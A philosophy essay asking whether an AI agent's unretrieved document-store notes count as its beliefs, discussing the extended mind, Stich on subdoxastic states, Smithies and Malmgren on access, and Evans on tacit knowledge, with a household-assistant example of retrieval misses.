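# Inferential integration as a requirement for belief, and the standing of documents an AI agent has not retrieved

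## Standing beliefs, document stores and the two questions

Inferential integration is the capacity of a state to combine with almost any of the subject's other beliefs to produce conclusions. Someone who believes that the bridge is shut can combine that with a belief about where the dentist is, or about what taxis cost, and draw a new conclusion each time. Some philosophers treat this capacity as a requirement for belief, so they hold that a state that carries information but cannot combine with the subject's other beliefs is not a belief.

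Philosophers developed the requirement for human minds, but it clearly bears on AI agents that pair a language model with a store, a searchable body of text outside the model's weights (the numbers that training fixes). At any given moment, nearly all the documents in the store are unretrieved, and an unretrieved document does not interact with anything else in the agent. Does this stop the agent from believing what the documents say? If two of them contradict each other, does that count against the agent's rationality?

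### Believing something while not thinking of it

At any moment, people are thinking about very little of what they believe. Philosophers call a belief occurrent while the person is thinking about it and standing (or dispositional) the rest of the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the example of Harry, who finds plaid ties hideous but seldom thinks about it. Saying that someone has a standing belief is a bit like saying that Corina runs a six-minute mile, which is true even while she is asleep, as long as she would actually do it under some conditions.

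Standing beliefs are useful mainly for explaining what people do. In *Access Internalism and the Extended Mind*, Smithies describes opening the fridge while thinking only about his plans for the day. He opens it because he wants milk in his coffee and believes there is some in the fridge. Without the standing belief, it is hard to explain why he opened the fridge or why doing so was sensible. Brie Gertler, however, holds that the mind consists only of occurrent states and conscious processes. If she is right, there are no standing beliefs, so a document cannot be one. Smithies finds this view extremely revisionary. In *Two versions of the extended mind thesis*, Farkas doubts that it would settle much, since a person's learning and plans remain that person's own whether or not they count as part of the mind.

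Nothing about a standing belief is present to consciousness, so the usual account of what makes it a belief is functionalist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) defines functionalism as the view that a mental state's identity depends on its causal relations with sensory stimulation, behaviour and other mental states, and not on what it is made of. Similarly, a hard drive is a hard drive because of what it does for the computer, whether it is plastic or steel and whether it uses magnetic tape or lasers. Many people reject functionalism about pain or colour experience, which they would rather characterise by how it feels. Farkas argues that standing states can't be characterised this way because they have no feel. Their content alone doesn't distinguish a belief from a desire either, so any theory of them has to appeal to their role at some point.

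Philosophers seldom spell out the functional role of belief, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four relations they often have in mind. Reflecting on premises one believes tends to produce belief in what plainly follows from them. Looking at a red shirt in good light tends to produce the belief that it is red. Believing that an action would bring about something one wants tends to produce an intention to do it. Believing something also tends to lead to saying so when the occasion suits. The relations to premises and to wants connect a belief to the subject's other states, so the functional role includes some integration. People disagree about how much integration a belief needs and how direct it must be.

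The same entry describes a hypothetical robot whose memory contains a sentence that means "the chemical formula for water is H2O". The robot can act as a human believer does because it is disposed to access the sentence when it is relevant and use it in an appropriate response. If the robot never accessed the sentence when it was relevant, we would be much less inclined to say that it had the belief.

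### From the store to the context window

An AI agent with a document store is close to being that robot. Its language model can use only the text in its context window and whatever training left in its weights, so anything in the store has to enter the window before the model can use it.

Before any request arrives, software cuts long documents into passages and leaves short notes whole. Each resulting entry then goes through an embedding model, a network that converts a text into a long list of numbers, or vector, in such a way that texts on similar subjects get vectors pointing in similar directions. These vectors make up the index. When a request comes in, the agent forms a query, which may simply be the request or may be a search phrase that the model writes for the purpose, and the same network converts the query into a vector $q$. The software scores every entry, with vector $e$, by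 something like the cosine of the angle between the two:

$$\text{score}(q,e)=\frac{q\cdot e}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert e\rVert}$$

Retrieval selects the $k$ entries with the highest scores and copies them into the context window next to the request. The model then writes its answer from what is in the window. The number $k$ is small. With $k=5$ and 10,000 entries, 9,995 entries contribute nothing to the answer.

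*Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how such agents are built, reports that most practical memory systems in assistants and coding agents follow this pattern, with recent material in the context window and the rest in a retrieval store. The weakness, according to the survey, is that if the search misses the right records, the system behaves as though it had never had them. Newer designs add links between entries or several rounds of searching. Longer context windows help too, but Zhou and colleagues don't think they remove the need to select, because long inputs are expensive and models attend to them unevenly.

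Suppose a household assistant has 10,000 notes in its store. It clearly accepts the notes, because it wrote each one down as true on learning it and relies on whatever it fetches without further checks. Four of the notes matter here.

- Note 1: Maya is allergic to peanuts.
- Note 2: Friday's dinner is for Maya and Tom.
- Note 3 (January): Tom lives at 12 Elm Street.
- Note 4 (June): Tom has moved to Leeds.

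The user asks for a satay recipe for Friday. The search returns note 2, which is about Friday and dinner. It doesn't return note 1, because note 1 mentions neither and enough of the other notes about food score higher. The assistant writes out a recipe with peanut sauce for a dinner that Maya will attend. It had access to everything it needed to avoid this. Its weights carry the general knowledge that satay usually comes with peanuts, and the guest list is in its context window. If it had searched for Maya's name after reading note 2, it would presumably have found the allergy in note 1, but it didn't search again.

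In July the user asks the agent to post Tom a parcel. Note 3 scores well because it looks like an address, but note 4 has no street in it and scores too low to be retrieved, so the agent sends the parcel to Elm Street.

### Otto's notebook

*The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) makes the best-known case for counting written notes as beliefs. It compares two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga thinks for a moment, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he learns in a notebook that he carries everywhere. He looks up the museum's address in the notebook and walks there. It seems clear that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed this before he opened the notebook.

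This argument relies on what philosophers now call the parity principle. Clark and Chalmers state it for processes. If a part of the world functions as a process that we would not hesitate to call cognitive if it happened in the head, then that part of the world is part of the cognitive process. Smithies applies the principle to beliefs, in steps. Anything that plays the same role as a belief is a belief. The information in Inga's memory plays that role. The information in Otto's notebook plays the same role as the information in Inga's memory, so it too is a belief. The first step requires functionalism, at least about belief. Wikforss (2014), in *Extended Belief and Extended Knowledge*, points out that anyone who thinks the neural basis of a belief is essential will immediately reject this step.

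Most of the dispute, though, is over whether the roles are the same. One could say that Otto at first believed only that the address was in his notebook, and formed a belief about the address itself when he read it. Clark and Chalmers reply that this adds a step about the notebook to every explanation of what Otto does, and that the step is as pointless as explaining Inga's walk by her beliefs about her memory. They also imagine a Twin Otto who once wrote down 51st Street by mistake, and so walks there. The natural explanation is that he and Otto have different beliefs, even though they are physically identical from the skin inwards.

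Clark and Chalmers consider several ways in which a notebook is worse than a memory, and call all of these differences shallow. Otto can't read his notebook in the shower, but Inga also loses access to her memory when she is asleep. Reading is slow, but so is recall for Inga's friend Lucy, whose memory is poorly connected to the rest of her mind, and Lucy still believes that the museum is on 53rd Street. In a note to the preprint, Clark and Chalmers mention Herbert Simon's remark that searching memory is not very different from searching the environment. Simon drew the opposite conclusion from theirs, that memory is an external resource. They credit him with treating the two alike, but suspect that his view makes the mind too small for most people.

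They do not say that every scrap of accessible information is a belief. Four features make Otto's case a clear one:

1. The notebook is a constant in his life. Where its contents would be relevant, he rarely acts without consulting it.
2. The information is directly available without difficulty.
3. On retrieving it, he automatically endorses it.
4. He consciously endorsed it at some point in the past, and it is in the notebook because he did.

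Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether belief requires past endorsement, since people can perhaps acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or memory tampering. They say the other three criteria certainly play a crucial role.

The household assistant meets most of the criteria on this list. It searches its store before every task, trusts what it finds, and accepted each note when writing it. Availability is less clear. The assistant should retrieve note 1 immediately if the user asks what Maya is allergic to, but it doesn't retrieve the note when the user asks for satay on Friday. Clark and Chalmers care about whether information is easily available when the subject needs it, and they concede that there might be a problem if Otto's notebook were often out of reach when its contents would be useful. By that standard, one missed note is no worse than one of Inga's lapses. But if the assistant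 often missed relevant notes, its store could fail their test even without an integration requirement.

### Lotte and the overextension of belief

The more famous worry is that the test is too easy to pass. Farkas introduces Lotte, who always carries an electronic reader containing a 37-volume history of Europe. The reader has a quick search function, and Lotte trusts the source completely and consults it whenever a question about English history comes up. She meets the conditions of constancy, availability and automatic endorsement, so it seems she came to believe the contents of all 37 volumes when the download finished, and is now an expert on the history of England.

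Farkas finds this hard to accept, because the learning belongs to the historian who mastered the subject, and hardly to Lotte. The historian's ability to see patterns and make connections doesn't fully explain the difference, since we also respect people who have only the dates and facts, and it is hard to respect Lotte even that much. In a later episode, Lotte passes her philosophy exams by repeating what a consultant tells her over a radio, then tells her professor that the answers were her own because the consultant's mind is partly hers. Wikforss gives the example of a phone that contains everything there is to know about the Icelandic fishing industry. Does its owner really have a standing belief that exports of marine products came to 252 billion krónur in 2011, up 14.4% on the year before?

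Requiring past endorsement would exclude most of the volumes from Lotte's beliefs, since she has never read them. Wikforss reports that Clark has hesitated to give up the condition for more or less this reason, and objects that one can't keep a condition on belief just to save the theory. Most ordinary beliefs would fail the condition anyway, because they are simple inferences from things the person has endorsed. Smithies suggests replacing it with a causal condition, that the subject typically stores what she consciously endorses. Lotte, as Farkas describes her, doesn't meet that condition either, because her own conclusions never get into the reader. But if she started typing them in, she would meet it, and the 37 volumes would again count among her beliefs.

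One can resist this argument without changing the account of belief. Perhaps Lotte believes what is in the volumes but doesn't know it, because knowledge requires a kind of cognitive responsibility. Wikforss replies that Lotte could have chosen her source extremely conscientiously, interviewing experts and so on, and still not be a historian. Farkas (2015), in *Belief may not be a necessary condition for knowledge*, suggests the reverse, that Otto may know the address without believing it. When asked if they know someone's number, people do say "sure" and then look it up on their phone.

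Wikforss prefers a stricter account of belief, on which ordinary beliefs interact directly with the subject's other beliefs and desires. The information in Otto's notebook is inert until he reads it, so it is merely information. Lotte lacks expertise on the same grounds, since the volumes have no direct connection with anything else she thinks. Similar requirements predate the Otto example. Stephen Stich used inferential isolation to distinguish beliefs from what he called subdoxastic states, which carry information and help to cause beliefs without being beliefs. Daniel Weiskopf raises a related objection to the Otto example, that notebook entries stay the same when connected beliefs change.

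An integration condition is attractive because it explains why Lotte is no expert without requiring that beliefs be inside the skull. Wikforss allows that a future device could hold some of a person's beliefs if its contents interacted fully with everything else in that person's mind. The condition also applies where past endorsement doesn't settle whether something is a belief. The household assistant, unlike Lotte, accepted every one of its notes, so if note 1 is not among its beliefs, the reason must be something other than a failure to accept it.

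### The argument, and the question about contradictions

Applied to the assistant, the argument goes like this:

1. A state is one of a subject's beliefs only if it can interact with the subject's other commitments, that is, with what the subject believes and is trying to do.
2. An entry that the agent has not retrieved cannot interact with the agent's other commitments.
3. So an entry that the agent has not retrieved is not one of its beliefs.

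If this is right, then while the assistant is writing the satay recipe, it does not believe that Maya is allergic to peanuts. At most, it has a way to form that belief.

The argument is valid if "can" means the same thing in both premises, and much of the difficulty comes from that condition. If "can" means "can as things stand, with no further step", the premise about entries is true, because an unretrieved note contributes nothing to what the model writes. But the premise about beliefs looks far too strong. Farkas describes someone who believes that she has a dentist's appointment on Wednesday afternoon and also believes that she will be attending a lecture. She can recall either belief in the appropriate context but has not put the two together, and we would still say that she has both.

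If "can" instead means "can, given some normal process of recall", the premise about beliefs is plausible but the premise about entries is doubtful, because the agent normally recalls things by searching the store, and note 1 would have combined with note 2 if the search had returned it. A defender of the argument has to find a sense of "can" that makes both premises true, presumably by showing that retrieval is a different kind of thing from remembering.

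It also matters what counts as the subject. If the subject is the language model alone, the store is outside it, as a library is outside its readers, and the conclusion follows easily. But Clark and Chalmers treat Otto and his notebook as a single cognitive system, so when Otto reads the notebook, information flows within the system rather than coming in through perception. If we treat the model, the search software and the store the same way, the notes are already inside the agent, and the argument has to show that being inside is not enough for belief.

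Notes 3 and 4 raise the question about rationality. If unretrieved entries are beliefs, then in July the assistant seems to believe both that Tom lives at 12 Elm Street, which is not in Leeds, and that he lives in Leeds. Wikforss uses this kind of result against extended belief. Lotte may think that the battle of Hastings was in 1096 while her reader gives 1066, and 37 volumes will contain much more that conflicts with what she thinks. If all of it counts as what she believes, then an apparently sensible person contradicts herself countless times just because the theory requires it.

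The assistant is a harder case. It posted a parcel to the wrong place with the right city on file, and "it had no belief about Leeds" sounds like a poor excuse for that. The two notes may not even contradict each other, since they have different dates. Tom could have lived at Elm Street in January and moved by June. The notes conflict only when something treats note 3 as current, as the assistant does when it retrieves that note without the other and copies the address onto a label.

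## Stich on beliefs and subdoxastic states

Much of the case for an integration requirement goes back to *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* (Stich 1978), a paper about perception and grammar. When a person sees a pig a few metres away, she comes to believe that a pig is nearby. Between the light reaching her eye and the belief forming, her visual system goes through many states that carry information. These are subdoxastic states, which help cause the belief but are not beliefs themselves.

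Epistemologists had long relied on the distinction between beliefs and subdoxastic states without saying much about the latter. Beliefs can't all rest on other beliefs without circularity or an infinite regress, so some must be non-inferential, and the states that produce those are subdoxastic. Psychologists in the 1970s mostly ignored the distinction. Stich grants that not every everyday distinction belongs in a science. But people draw this one so readily and consistently that he thinks they must be responding to something, and he wants to know what that is before psychology discards the distinction.

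### Grammar, dots and pupils

Stich considers a speaker with no training in grammar who has just learned from a few examples how to use the words "grammatical" and "ungrammatical". She hears a new sentence and says that it is grammatical. Presumably she believes this, but she can't say how she reached the verdict. Some mechanism in her must draw on information about her language. To keep the example simple, Stich supposes that the mechanism stores grammatical rules, though he suspects that this is false of real speakers. Intuitively, she doesn't believe the rules. So a person can carry information for years, and form many beliefs with its help, without believing the information itself.

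Stich's second example comes from experiments by Julesz on depth perception. Julesz showed people two copies of a random pattern of black and white dots, one to each eye. Because the dots were random, the pattern itself held no clue to depth. When the copies were identical, people saw no depth. When Julesz shifted a section of one copy sideways, that section seemed to lie in front of the rest or behind it, depending on whether he had moved it toward the nose or the ears. The visual system must therefore register the disparity between the two retinal images. Participants believe that some dots look nearer than others, but they have no beliefs about retinal disparity, and most have probably never heard of it.

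The psychologist E. H. Hess showed men two photographs of a girl, identical except that he had retouched one to enlarge her pupils. The men regularly said she looked more attractive in the retouched photograph, but they couldn't explain why and generally couldn't point to any difference. Something in them had detected the larger pupils. This case is harder than the others because its content is ordinary. Anyone can understand the claim that one pair of pupils is larger than another, and could come to believe it by looking again.

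### Access and inferential integration

Stich explains these verdicts by two features of ordinary belief. One is access to consciousness. A normal, cooperative adult who believes something will generally say so when asked whether it is true. She can also say whether she believes it, which toddlers often can't do even when they can say whether it is true. Someone who is paralysed or intends to lie will still usually have the occurrent belief when asked.

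The unconscious beliefs of psychoanalysis look like an exception, so Stich makes access conditional, requiring only that the subject would have access to the belief if no psychological mechanism were blocking it. He would be much more reluctant to accept a category of beliefs that are inaccessible to consciousness by nature, as grammatical rules and retinal disparities seem to be. If speakers were aware of the rules of their grammar, linguists would find it far easier to write them down.

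Access doesn't settle the case of the pupils, since at least some of Hess's subjects might have noticed the difference if he had asked. In this respect the state is like any standing belief, and Stich admits that the intuition against calling it a belief is weakest here. He suggests that a question about the pupils would lead a subject to form a new belief, whereas a question about his mother's maiden name would bring back an old one. This distinction needs an independent reason, which Stich finds in the other feature, inferential integration.

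Stich calls beliefs "inferentially promiscuous", meaning that almost any belief can lead to almost any other, given suitable further beliefs. His claim is about the number of potential routes from one belief to another, so it allows that people may not draw every conclusion that follows from what they believe, and that some of their inferences may be invalid. It also allows that some logically permissible inferences may be psychologically impossible, and that there may be beliefs nobody could acquire by inference.

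Stich's best-known illustration uses a grammatical rule, $r$. Suppose you believe that if $r$ is a rule of your language, then the linguist Noam Chomsky is seriously mistaken. Suppose also that your language system stores $r$. You will not combine the belief with the stored rule and conclude that Chomsky is mistaken, but you probably would draw that conclusion if you believed $r$, even wrongly. Similarly, a linguist who believes that no rule of grammar has a certain property can give up that generalisation on coming to believe in a rule that has it, but won't do so merely because they store the rule, as every competent speaker is supposed to.

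Stich claims only that subdoxastic states are comparatively isolated. The stored rule helps to produce beliefs about what people have said and which sentences are grammatical, and he is willing to count those processes as inferences. But the rule can lead to only a narrow range of beliefs.

Inferences from beliefs to subdoxastic states are similarly scarce. A state in someone's visual system might represent a dot on the left retina as lying five seconds of arc nearer the nose than its counterpart on the right. She could acquire the *belief* that the dot lies there by hearing it from a trustworthy person, reading it off an instrument, or inferring it from a belief about something else, if she also believed a conditional linking the two. But probably no belief could lead her by inference to the subdoxastic state.

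On this comparison, the household assistant's notes look more like beliefs than subdoxastic states. Note 1, about Maya's allergy, could contribute to a recipe, a shopping list, a choice of restaurant or a letter to an airline. The assistant could have written it after hearing about the allergy from Maya or inferring it from a medical form. The note could therefore result from many inferences and contribute to many others, although the assistant must retrieve it before using it. A stored grammatical rule has a much narrower range of connections, and no search will let a speaker reason from it.

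The pupils are a closer match. Stich imagines a man who believes that the girl's earlobes are larger in one photograph. If he also believed that her pupils were larger in it, he might conclude that several of her features were. The subdoxastic state won't lead him to that conclusion unless it first gives rise to a conscious belief about the pupils. Someone who denies that the assistant believes note 1 can likewise say that the note contributes to reasoning only by first producing a belief. The match is still imperfect, because the assistant could have written note 1 on almost any grounds, while very few beliefs, if any, could have produced the state that registers the pupils.

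Being written in plain English does little to show that note 1 is a belief. Stich sees no special difficulty in putting the content of a subdoxastic state into words. On his account, a state represents that something is so if it resembles the corresponding belief in some interesting way, for instance in its usual causes or in some of the inferences it enters into. How much resemblance we should require depends on the purpose of the description. So a note can represent that Maya is allergic to peanuts whether or not it is a belief.

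### Harman on inference and belief

If inference relates only beliefs to beliefs, Stich's position faces a problem, because he has allowed that subdoxastic states may take part in inferences. Gilbert Harman had already argued along these lines in *Thought* (1973). Perceivers use cues such as overlapping surfaces and texture gradients to judge distance. Harman finds it natural to call this inference, just as it is natural to say that a computer infers things. Inference also helps determine how things look, so he doesn't think it can start from beliefs about how things look. He traces it back to stimulations of the retina. The perceiver uses these stimulations as one uses beliefs in inference, so Harman concludes that there is some reason to say she believes them.

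This would erase the boundary between beliefs and subdoxastic states, since every state from the retina upwards would count as a belief. Oddly, if the household assistant's search counts as inference, the similarity scores that rank the notes would also be as good candidates for belief as anything written in the notes.

Stich largely accepts the claim about perception, though he doesn't think that the naturalness of the word "inference" supports it. For him, the claim depends on whether the processes behind perception work in fundamentally the same way as ordinary reasoning. This is an empirical question, and in 1978 psychologists didn't understand either process well enough to settle it, although Stich thought that recent models made the similarity plausible. He rejects the principle that only beliefs can take part in inference. If psychologists find inference deep in the visual system,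 he would say that inference relates more kinds of state than people had supposed, including states that aren't beliefs.

Harman stretches "belief" to save a principle about inference, while Stich gives up the principle to keep the word's old meaning. Stich argues that the dispute is more than verbal, because it concerns whether the old boundary separates states that differ psychologically. If it does, adopting Harman's usage won't remove the difference, and psychologists would need a new word for the accessible, well-connected states that everyone used to call beliefs.

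Harman's own discussion gives Stich some support. If a retinal stimulation is a belief, one should be able to say what the perceiver believes. The obvious answer is that her retina is being stimulated in a certain way, but Harman admits that a typical perceiver knows nothing about her retinal nerve. He says instead that the stimulations are themselves the data, and that it may be impossible to express their content in words. Stich thinks any proposed sentence would meet the same objection, because the perceiver would be unable to report what it said and could hardly reason from it. In his view, Harman has treated the difference between beliefs and subdoxastic states as a problem about language.

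Stich claims only to have a plausible case that the everyday distinction between beliefs and subdoxastic states marks a real boundary, and that psychologists who neglect it will miss something. He describes his account as part of an analysis of the ordinary concept of belief, but he never says that a state is a belief if and only if it is accessible and integrated. He talks about typical beliefs and ordinary circumstances, and sets no minimum number of inferential routes. The argument about the household assistant makes interaction with the subject's other commitments a strict condition on belief, so its defender needs more than Stich provides. Such a condition would also need careful wording, because ordinary beliefs are themselves imperfectly integrated.

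### When access and integration come apart

In Stich's examples, the two features mostly go together. He ends by asking why, and says he has a hunch that it is no accident. Smithies thinks we should look at cases where one occurs without the other. In a 2019 blog post, also called *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, he starts from a difference that Stich's paper doesn't discuss, which is that beliefs, unlike subdoxastic states, are subject to norms of rationality. Inconsistent beliefs count against a person's rationality, but a linguist isn't irrational if her language system represents a principle of syntax that she rejects. If unretrieved notes were subdoxastic states in this sense, the assistant could store two incompatible addresses for Tom without being irrational.

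Smithies thinks that some further, non-normative difference must explain why the norms apply only to beliefs. He alters Stich's example about Chomsky in two ways to find out whether that difference is access or integration.

- **Accessible but isolated.** You believe that if $r$, then Chomsky is mistaken. When you consider whether $r$ is true, you are disposed to judge that it is. Yet you are not disposed to infer that Chomsky is mistaken. This seems irrational, because you are committed to the conclusion. Smithies holds that only a belief could commit you in this way, so your representation of $r$ is a belief despite its isolation.
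- **Integrated but inaccessible.** You believe the same conditional, and your representation of $r$ leads you to infer that Chomsky is mistaken. But when you consider whether $r$ is true, you are not disposed to judge that it is. This also seems irrational. If you wouldn't judge that $r$ is true, you have no business drawing the conclusion from the conditional alone. Smithies infers that the representation doesn't commit you to anything, so it is subdoxastic.

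If Smithies is right about both cases, access alone distinguishes beliefs from subdoxastic states. On this view, to believe something is to be disposed to judge it true when you consider it, where a judgment is a conscious experience. *The Mental Lives of Zombies* links this to critical reflection. Roughly, a belief is rational if it would survive an idealised process of reflection, and people can reflect only on what introspection makes available to them. Even apart from the Chomsky cases, Smithies doubts that integration could explain why beliefs are subject to rational norms. Some psychologists think that people detect cheats with a specialised module that draws on only a narrow range of information, yet the reasoning involved may still be rational or irrational. Conversely, if background beliefs influence some perceptual processes, those processes are not isolated, but it makes no sense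 to call them unreasonable.

The inaccessible case seems weaker than the isolated one. A defender of integration could say that you do believe $r$, that you rightly draw the conclusion from it, and that your mistake is failing to judge that $r$ is true. This would explain just as well why you seem irrational. To rule it out, Smithies needs to show that the fault lies in the inference rather than the missing judgment, which comes close to assuming that access is what matters.

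In *Beliefs as Dispositions to Make Judgments*, a reply to Smithies's book on consciousness, Malmgren concentrates on the isolated case. She thinks the description leaves out why you fail to draw the conclusion. Your representation of $r$ might be integrated in the normal way, but something, such as a brain injury, might be interfering with it. In that case, the failure may well seem irrational, but the case doesn't separate access from integration, because a representation can be integrated even when something interferes with it. Alternatively, the representation might be isolated because the human mind normally works that way, as it does with a stored grammatical rule. Malmgren then finds it much less clear that you are irrational, since she doubts that rationality could require operations that we can't perform without substantially reconfiguring our minds.

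Malmgren makes the same point about Capgras delusion, in which a patient is convinced that an impostor has replaced a spouse. Smithies takes these patients to have beliefs that are accessible but isolated. Malmgren replies that the delusion probably results from damage to normal functions, so it is weak evidence about whether a belief could be isolated by its nature. She also objects that Smithies doesn't explain how integration relates to rational norms. Integration is a matter of how a mind works, specifically which states tend to combine with which. A state could combine widely with others and still conflict with them, and an isolated state could happen to agree with everything else the person believes.

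Smithies, in *Belief as a Feeling of Conviction*, has since defended a stronger example. Karl feels convinced that an impostor has replaced his wife, but the feeling doesn't make him anxious or lead him to call the police. Smithies stipulates that it plays none of the usual causal roles of belief. Karl still seems irrational, both because he has almost no evidence for his conviction and because he does nothing about it. Smithies argues that we can't explain this irrationality unless Karl's conviction is subject to the norms for belief, and that whatever is subject to those norms is a belief. The example makes it harder to attribute the conviction's isolation to ordinary interference. But it works only if a conviction with no effect on anything else Karl thinks or does could still be about his wife, and many functionalists will dispute that.

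Malmgren prefers a mixed view, on which some dispositions may be essential to belief but a person also needs enough of the others that usually accompany it. On her account of the norms, which she only sketches, a state must be open to introspection and reflection, and the subject must be able to revise it directly by deliberating. She also thinks some states have neither property but still combine quite widely with a person's attitudes. If so, being well integrated is not enough to make a state a belief, though it may still be necessary.

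The access test has problems even if one sets aside the question of what consciousness is. In *La distinción doxástico-subdoxástico*, Skidelsky (2007) discusses objections by Martin Davies. People who reason from "if $p$ then $q$" and $p$ to $q$ can often state their premises but not the general rule they are following. The rule is outside consciousness, yet Davies doesn't think it obviously belongs with the subdoxastic states, since it governs reasoning among beliefs. Skidelsky replies that one can restrict the test to states and exclude processes. Language processing would still involve inaccessible states, because a process needs representations to work on. Davies wants to replace access with a requirement that the subject have the concepts needed to think the content. Skidelsky argues that this doesn't yield a principled boundary either, although she accepts that there is an intuitive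 distinction to explain.

Smithies argues that a creature without consciousness could have states that carry information and guide its behaviour, but could not have beliefs, even if it functioned exactly as a person does. On this criterion, if the household assistant has no conscious experience, it believes neither note 1 nor the text in its context window. Retrieval then makes no difference to what it believes, so the criterion does not address the original question about unretrieved documents.

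Stich's notion of access also includes the ability to report, and one can test for that ability without deciding whether the assistant is conscious. The assistant can report note 1 when the user asks about Maya's allergy, but the note has no effect on the satay recipe. This is close to Smithies's isolated case, with an answer to a question in place of a conscious judgment.

Malmgren's question about why the inference fails therefore arises here too. The assistant's unretrieved notes are isolated by design, so no repair would change that. Malmgren doubts that isolation by design is irrational, but her reason doesn't excuse the recipe, because the design also includes retrieval. A second search could have found the allergy without any redesign.

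## Evans on tacit knowledge and the many uses of a belief

Three years after Stich's paper, the Oxford philosopher Gareth Evans proposed a stricter connection between belief and integration. "Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge" (1981) also concerns speakers who cannot state the rules of their own language, but it deals with rules of meaning.

In the tradition of the philosopher Donald Davidson, a theory of meaning for a language has a finite number of axioms about words and ways of combining them. These entail a theorem for each sentence, usually stating the condition under which the sentence is true. Philosophers hoped that such theories would help explain how people with finite abilities can understand an unlimited number of sentences, including ones they have never heard. Wright (1986) points out in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?* that this is a question about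 actual people, so the axioms have to correspond to something in them. The simplest proposal is that speakers believe the axioms without realising it and work out from them what new sentences mean.

At the other extreme, the axioms might describe what speakers do without describing anything they know. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* compares this to a cyclist rounding a corner. A complicated set of equations describes her movements, but she doesn't need to know them to keep her balance. Evans's view lies between the two. He denies that speakers believe the axioms, but he thinks the right axioms reveal how a speaker's understanding is organised. He calls the speaker's relation to these axioms tacit knowledge.

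### A language of one hundred sentences

Evans imagines a language with ten names, $a$, $b$, $c$ and so on, and ten predicates, $F$, $G$, $H$ and so on. A sentence consists of one predicate and one name, so there are 100 sentences. Suppose that $a$ names John, $b$ names Harry, $F$ means "is bald" and $G$ means "is happy". Then $Fa$ means that John is bald. At least two theories give the right meaning for every sentence:

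- The list theory has 100 axioms, one for each sentence. One axiom is that $Fa$ is true if and only if John is bald.
- The compositional theory has 21 axioms. Ten specify what the names refer to, and ten specify which objects satisfy each predicate. The last is that a sentence is true if and only if the object named satisfies the predicate.

Evans defines tacit knowledge of an axiom as a disposition to make certain judgments. A speaker tacitly knows that $a$ refers to John if and only if she has the following disposition, for any predicate $\Phi$ and any property $\psi$: if she tacitly knows that an object satisfies $\Phi$ if and only if it is $\psi$, and she hears $\Phi a$, then she will judge that it is true if and only if John is $\psi$. For example, if she tacitly knows that bald things satisfy $F$, she will judge on hearing $Fa$ that it is true if and only if John is bald. The definition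 for predicates works the same way, with names varying instead of predicates.

So far this doesn't favour either theory, because a speaker who fits one will make the same 100 judgments as a speaker who fits the other. Evans therefore requires a disposition to be an underlying state that causes the judgments. On the list theory a speaker has 100 such states, but on the compositional theory she has 20, one for each word. Two of these states help cause her reaction to any sentence, and each contributes to her understanding of ten.

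Evidence could favour one theory over the other. If someone has learned $Fa$, $Fb$ and $Ga$, and then understands $Gb$ the first time she hears it, she has presumably learned something about the separate words. If an illness leaves her unable to understand any of the ten sentences containing $a$, it has probably damaged a single state on which they all depended. Evans thought a satisfactory account of the speaker's neurophysiology would be decisive.

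### The rat and the poison

Evans explains why these states aren't beliefs by comparing a rat with a person. A rat that gets ill after eating a certain food will avoid it afterwards, and people might casually say that the rat believes the food is poisonous. A person who believes this may avoid the food too, but the same belief can lead her to do other things, depending on what she wants. She may keep the food away from her family, or serve it to them. In Wright's retelling, she might eat a little more every day to build up immunity, take a large dose to kill herself, or take a smaller one to make herself too ill to meet an obligation.

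Evans, as quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holds that it is essential to a belief to be "at the service of many distinct projects", and that other beliefs mediate its influence on each project. These are separate requirements. Suppose the bad food also made the rat drink more, groom less and stay near its nest whenever it smelled the food again. The state behind these changes would have many effects, but if they followed automatically, whatever else was going on in the rat, they would just be a set of reflexes. A person's belief about poison has no fixed effect on her behavior, because what she does also depends on her other beliefs and what she wants.

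The only relevant desire we can attribute to the rat is a desire to avoid distress. Wright concludes that calling its state a belief adds nothing to the claim that the food once made it ill and that it now avoids the food. He would reconsider if the rat kept its young away from the food, moved some to an aggressor's feeding place and slipped some into an experimenter's tea.

Belief and tacit knowledge also differ in whether the subject needs the relevant concepts. Someone who believes that the food is poisonous has a concept of poison, which she can also use in thoughts about mushrooms or the tea. Evans thinks we can describe a state of tacit knowledge in terms of concepts that the subject lacks, because the state is "inferentially insulated from the rest of the subject's thoughts and beliefs" (quoted in the blog post *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?*, 2020). A speaker can have the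 state that corresponds to an axiom about $F$ without a concept of what it is for an object to satisfy a predicate.

Evans thinks the states behind language are like the rat's state. The state for $a$ helps the speaker to use and understand ten sentences, but its information is "not even potentially at the service of any other project of the agent". Knowing what a whole sentence means is different, because it may lead her to agree with the sentence, lie or keep quiet, depending on her other beliefs and desires. Wright thinks the axioms are even worse candidates for belief than the rat's state. We can at least imagine how the rat would have to behave for us to take seriously the idea that it has a belief. But it is hard to name any desire that combines with an axiom to produce understanding, or to say what else a speaker would do with the axiom if she wanted something different.

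Wright also considers whether speakers might intend to conform to the axioms without believing them, but he is pessimistic. The proposal has some initial appeal because the intention to avoid a food seems to show itself only in avoiding it. But a person can also show an intention through misguided attempts to carry it out, or by finding another route when one fails. Intentions are therefore about as flexible as beliefs, and the axioms don't seem to have that flexibility.

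Evans mentions another difference between belief and tacit knowledge. Someone can go on believing something and still act wrongly because she doesn't think of it at the right moment. Evans says this makes no sense for tacit knowledge, since the speaker never uses the information by thinking of it.

### The Generality Constraint

Evans developed the point about concepts in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), published after his death. His Generality Constraint is a condition on having thoughts. If someone can think that $a$ is $F$, she must also be able to think that $a$ is $G$, for every property $G$ she has a conception of, and that $b$ is $F$, for every object $b$ she can think about. So a person who can think that John is bald and that Harry is happy can also think that John is happy and that Harry is bald. Evans allows exceptions where a property doesn't sensibly apply to an object.

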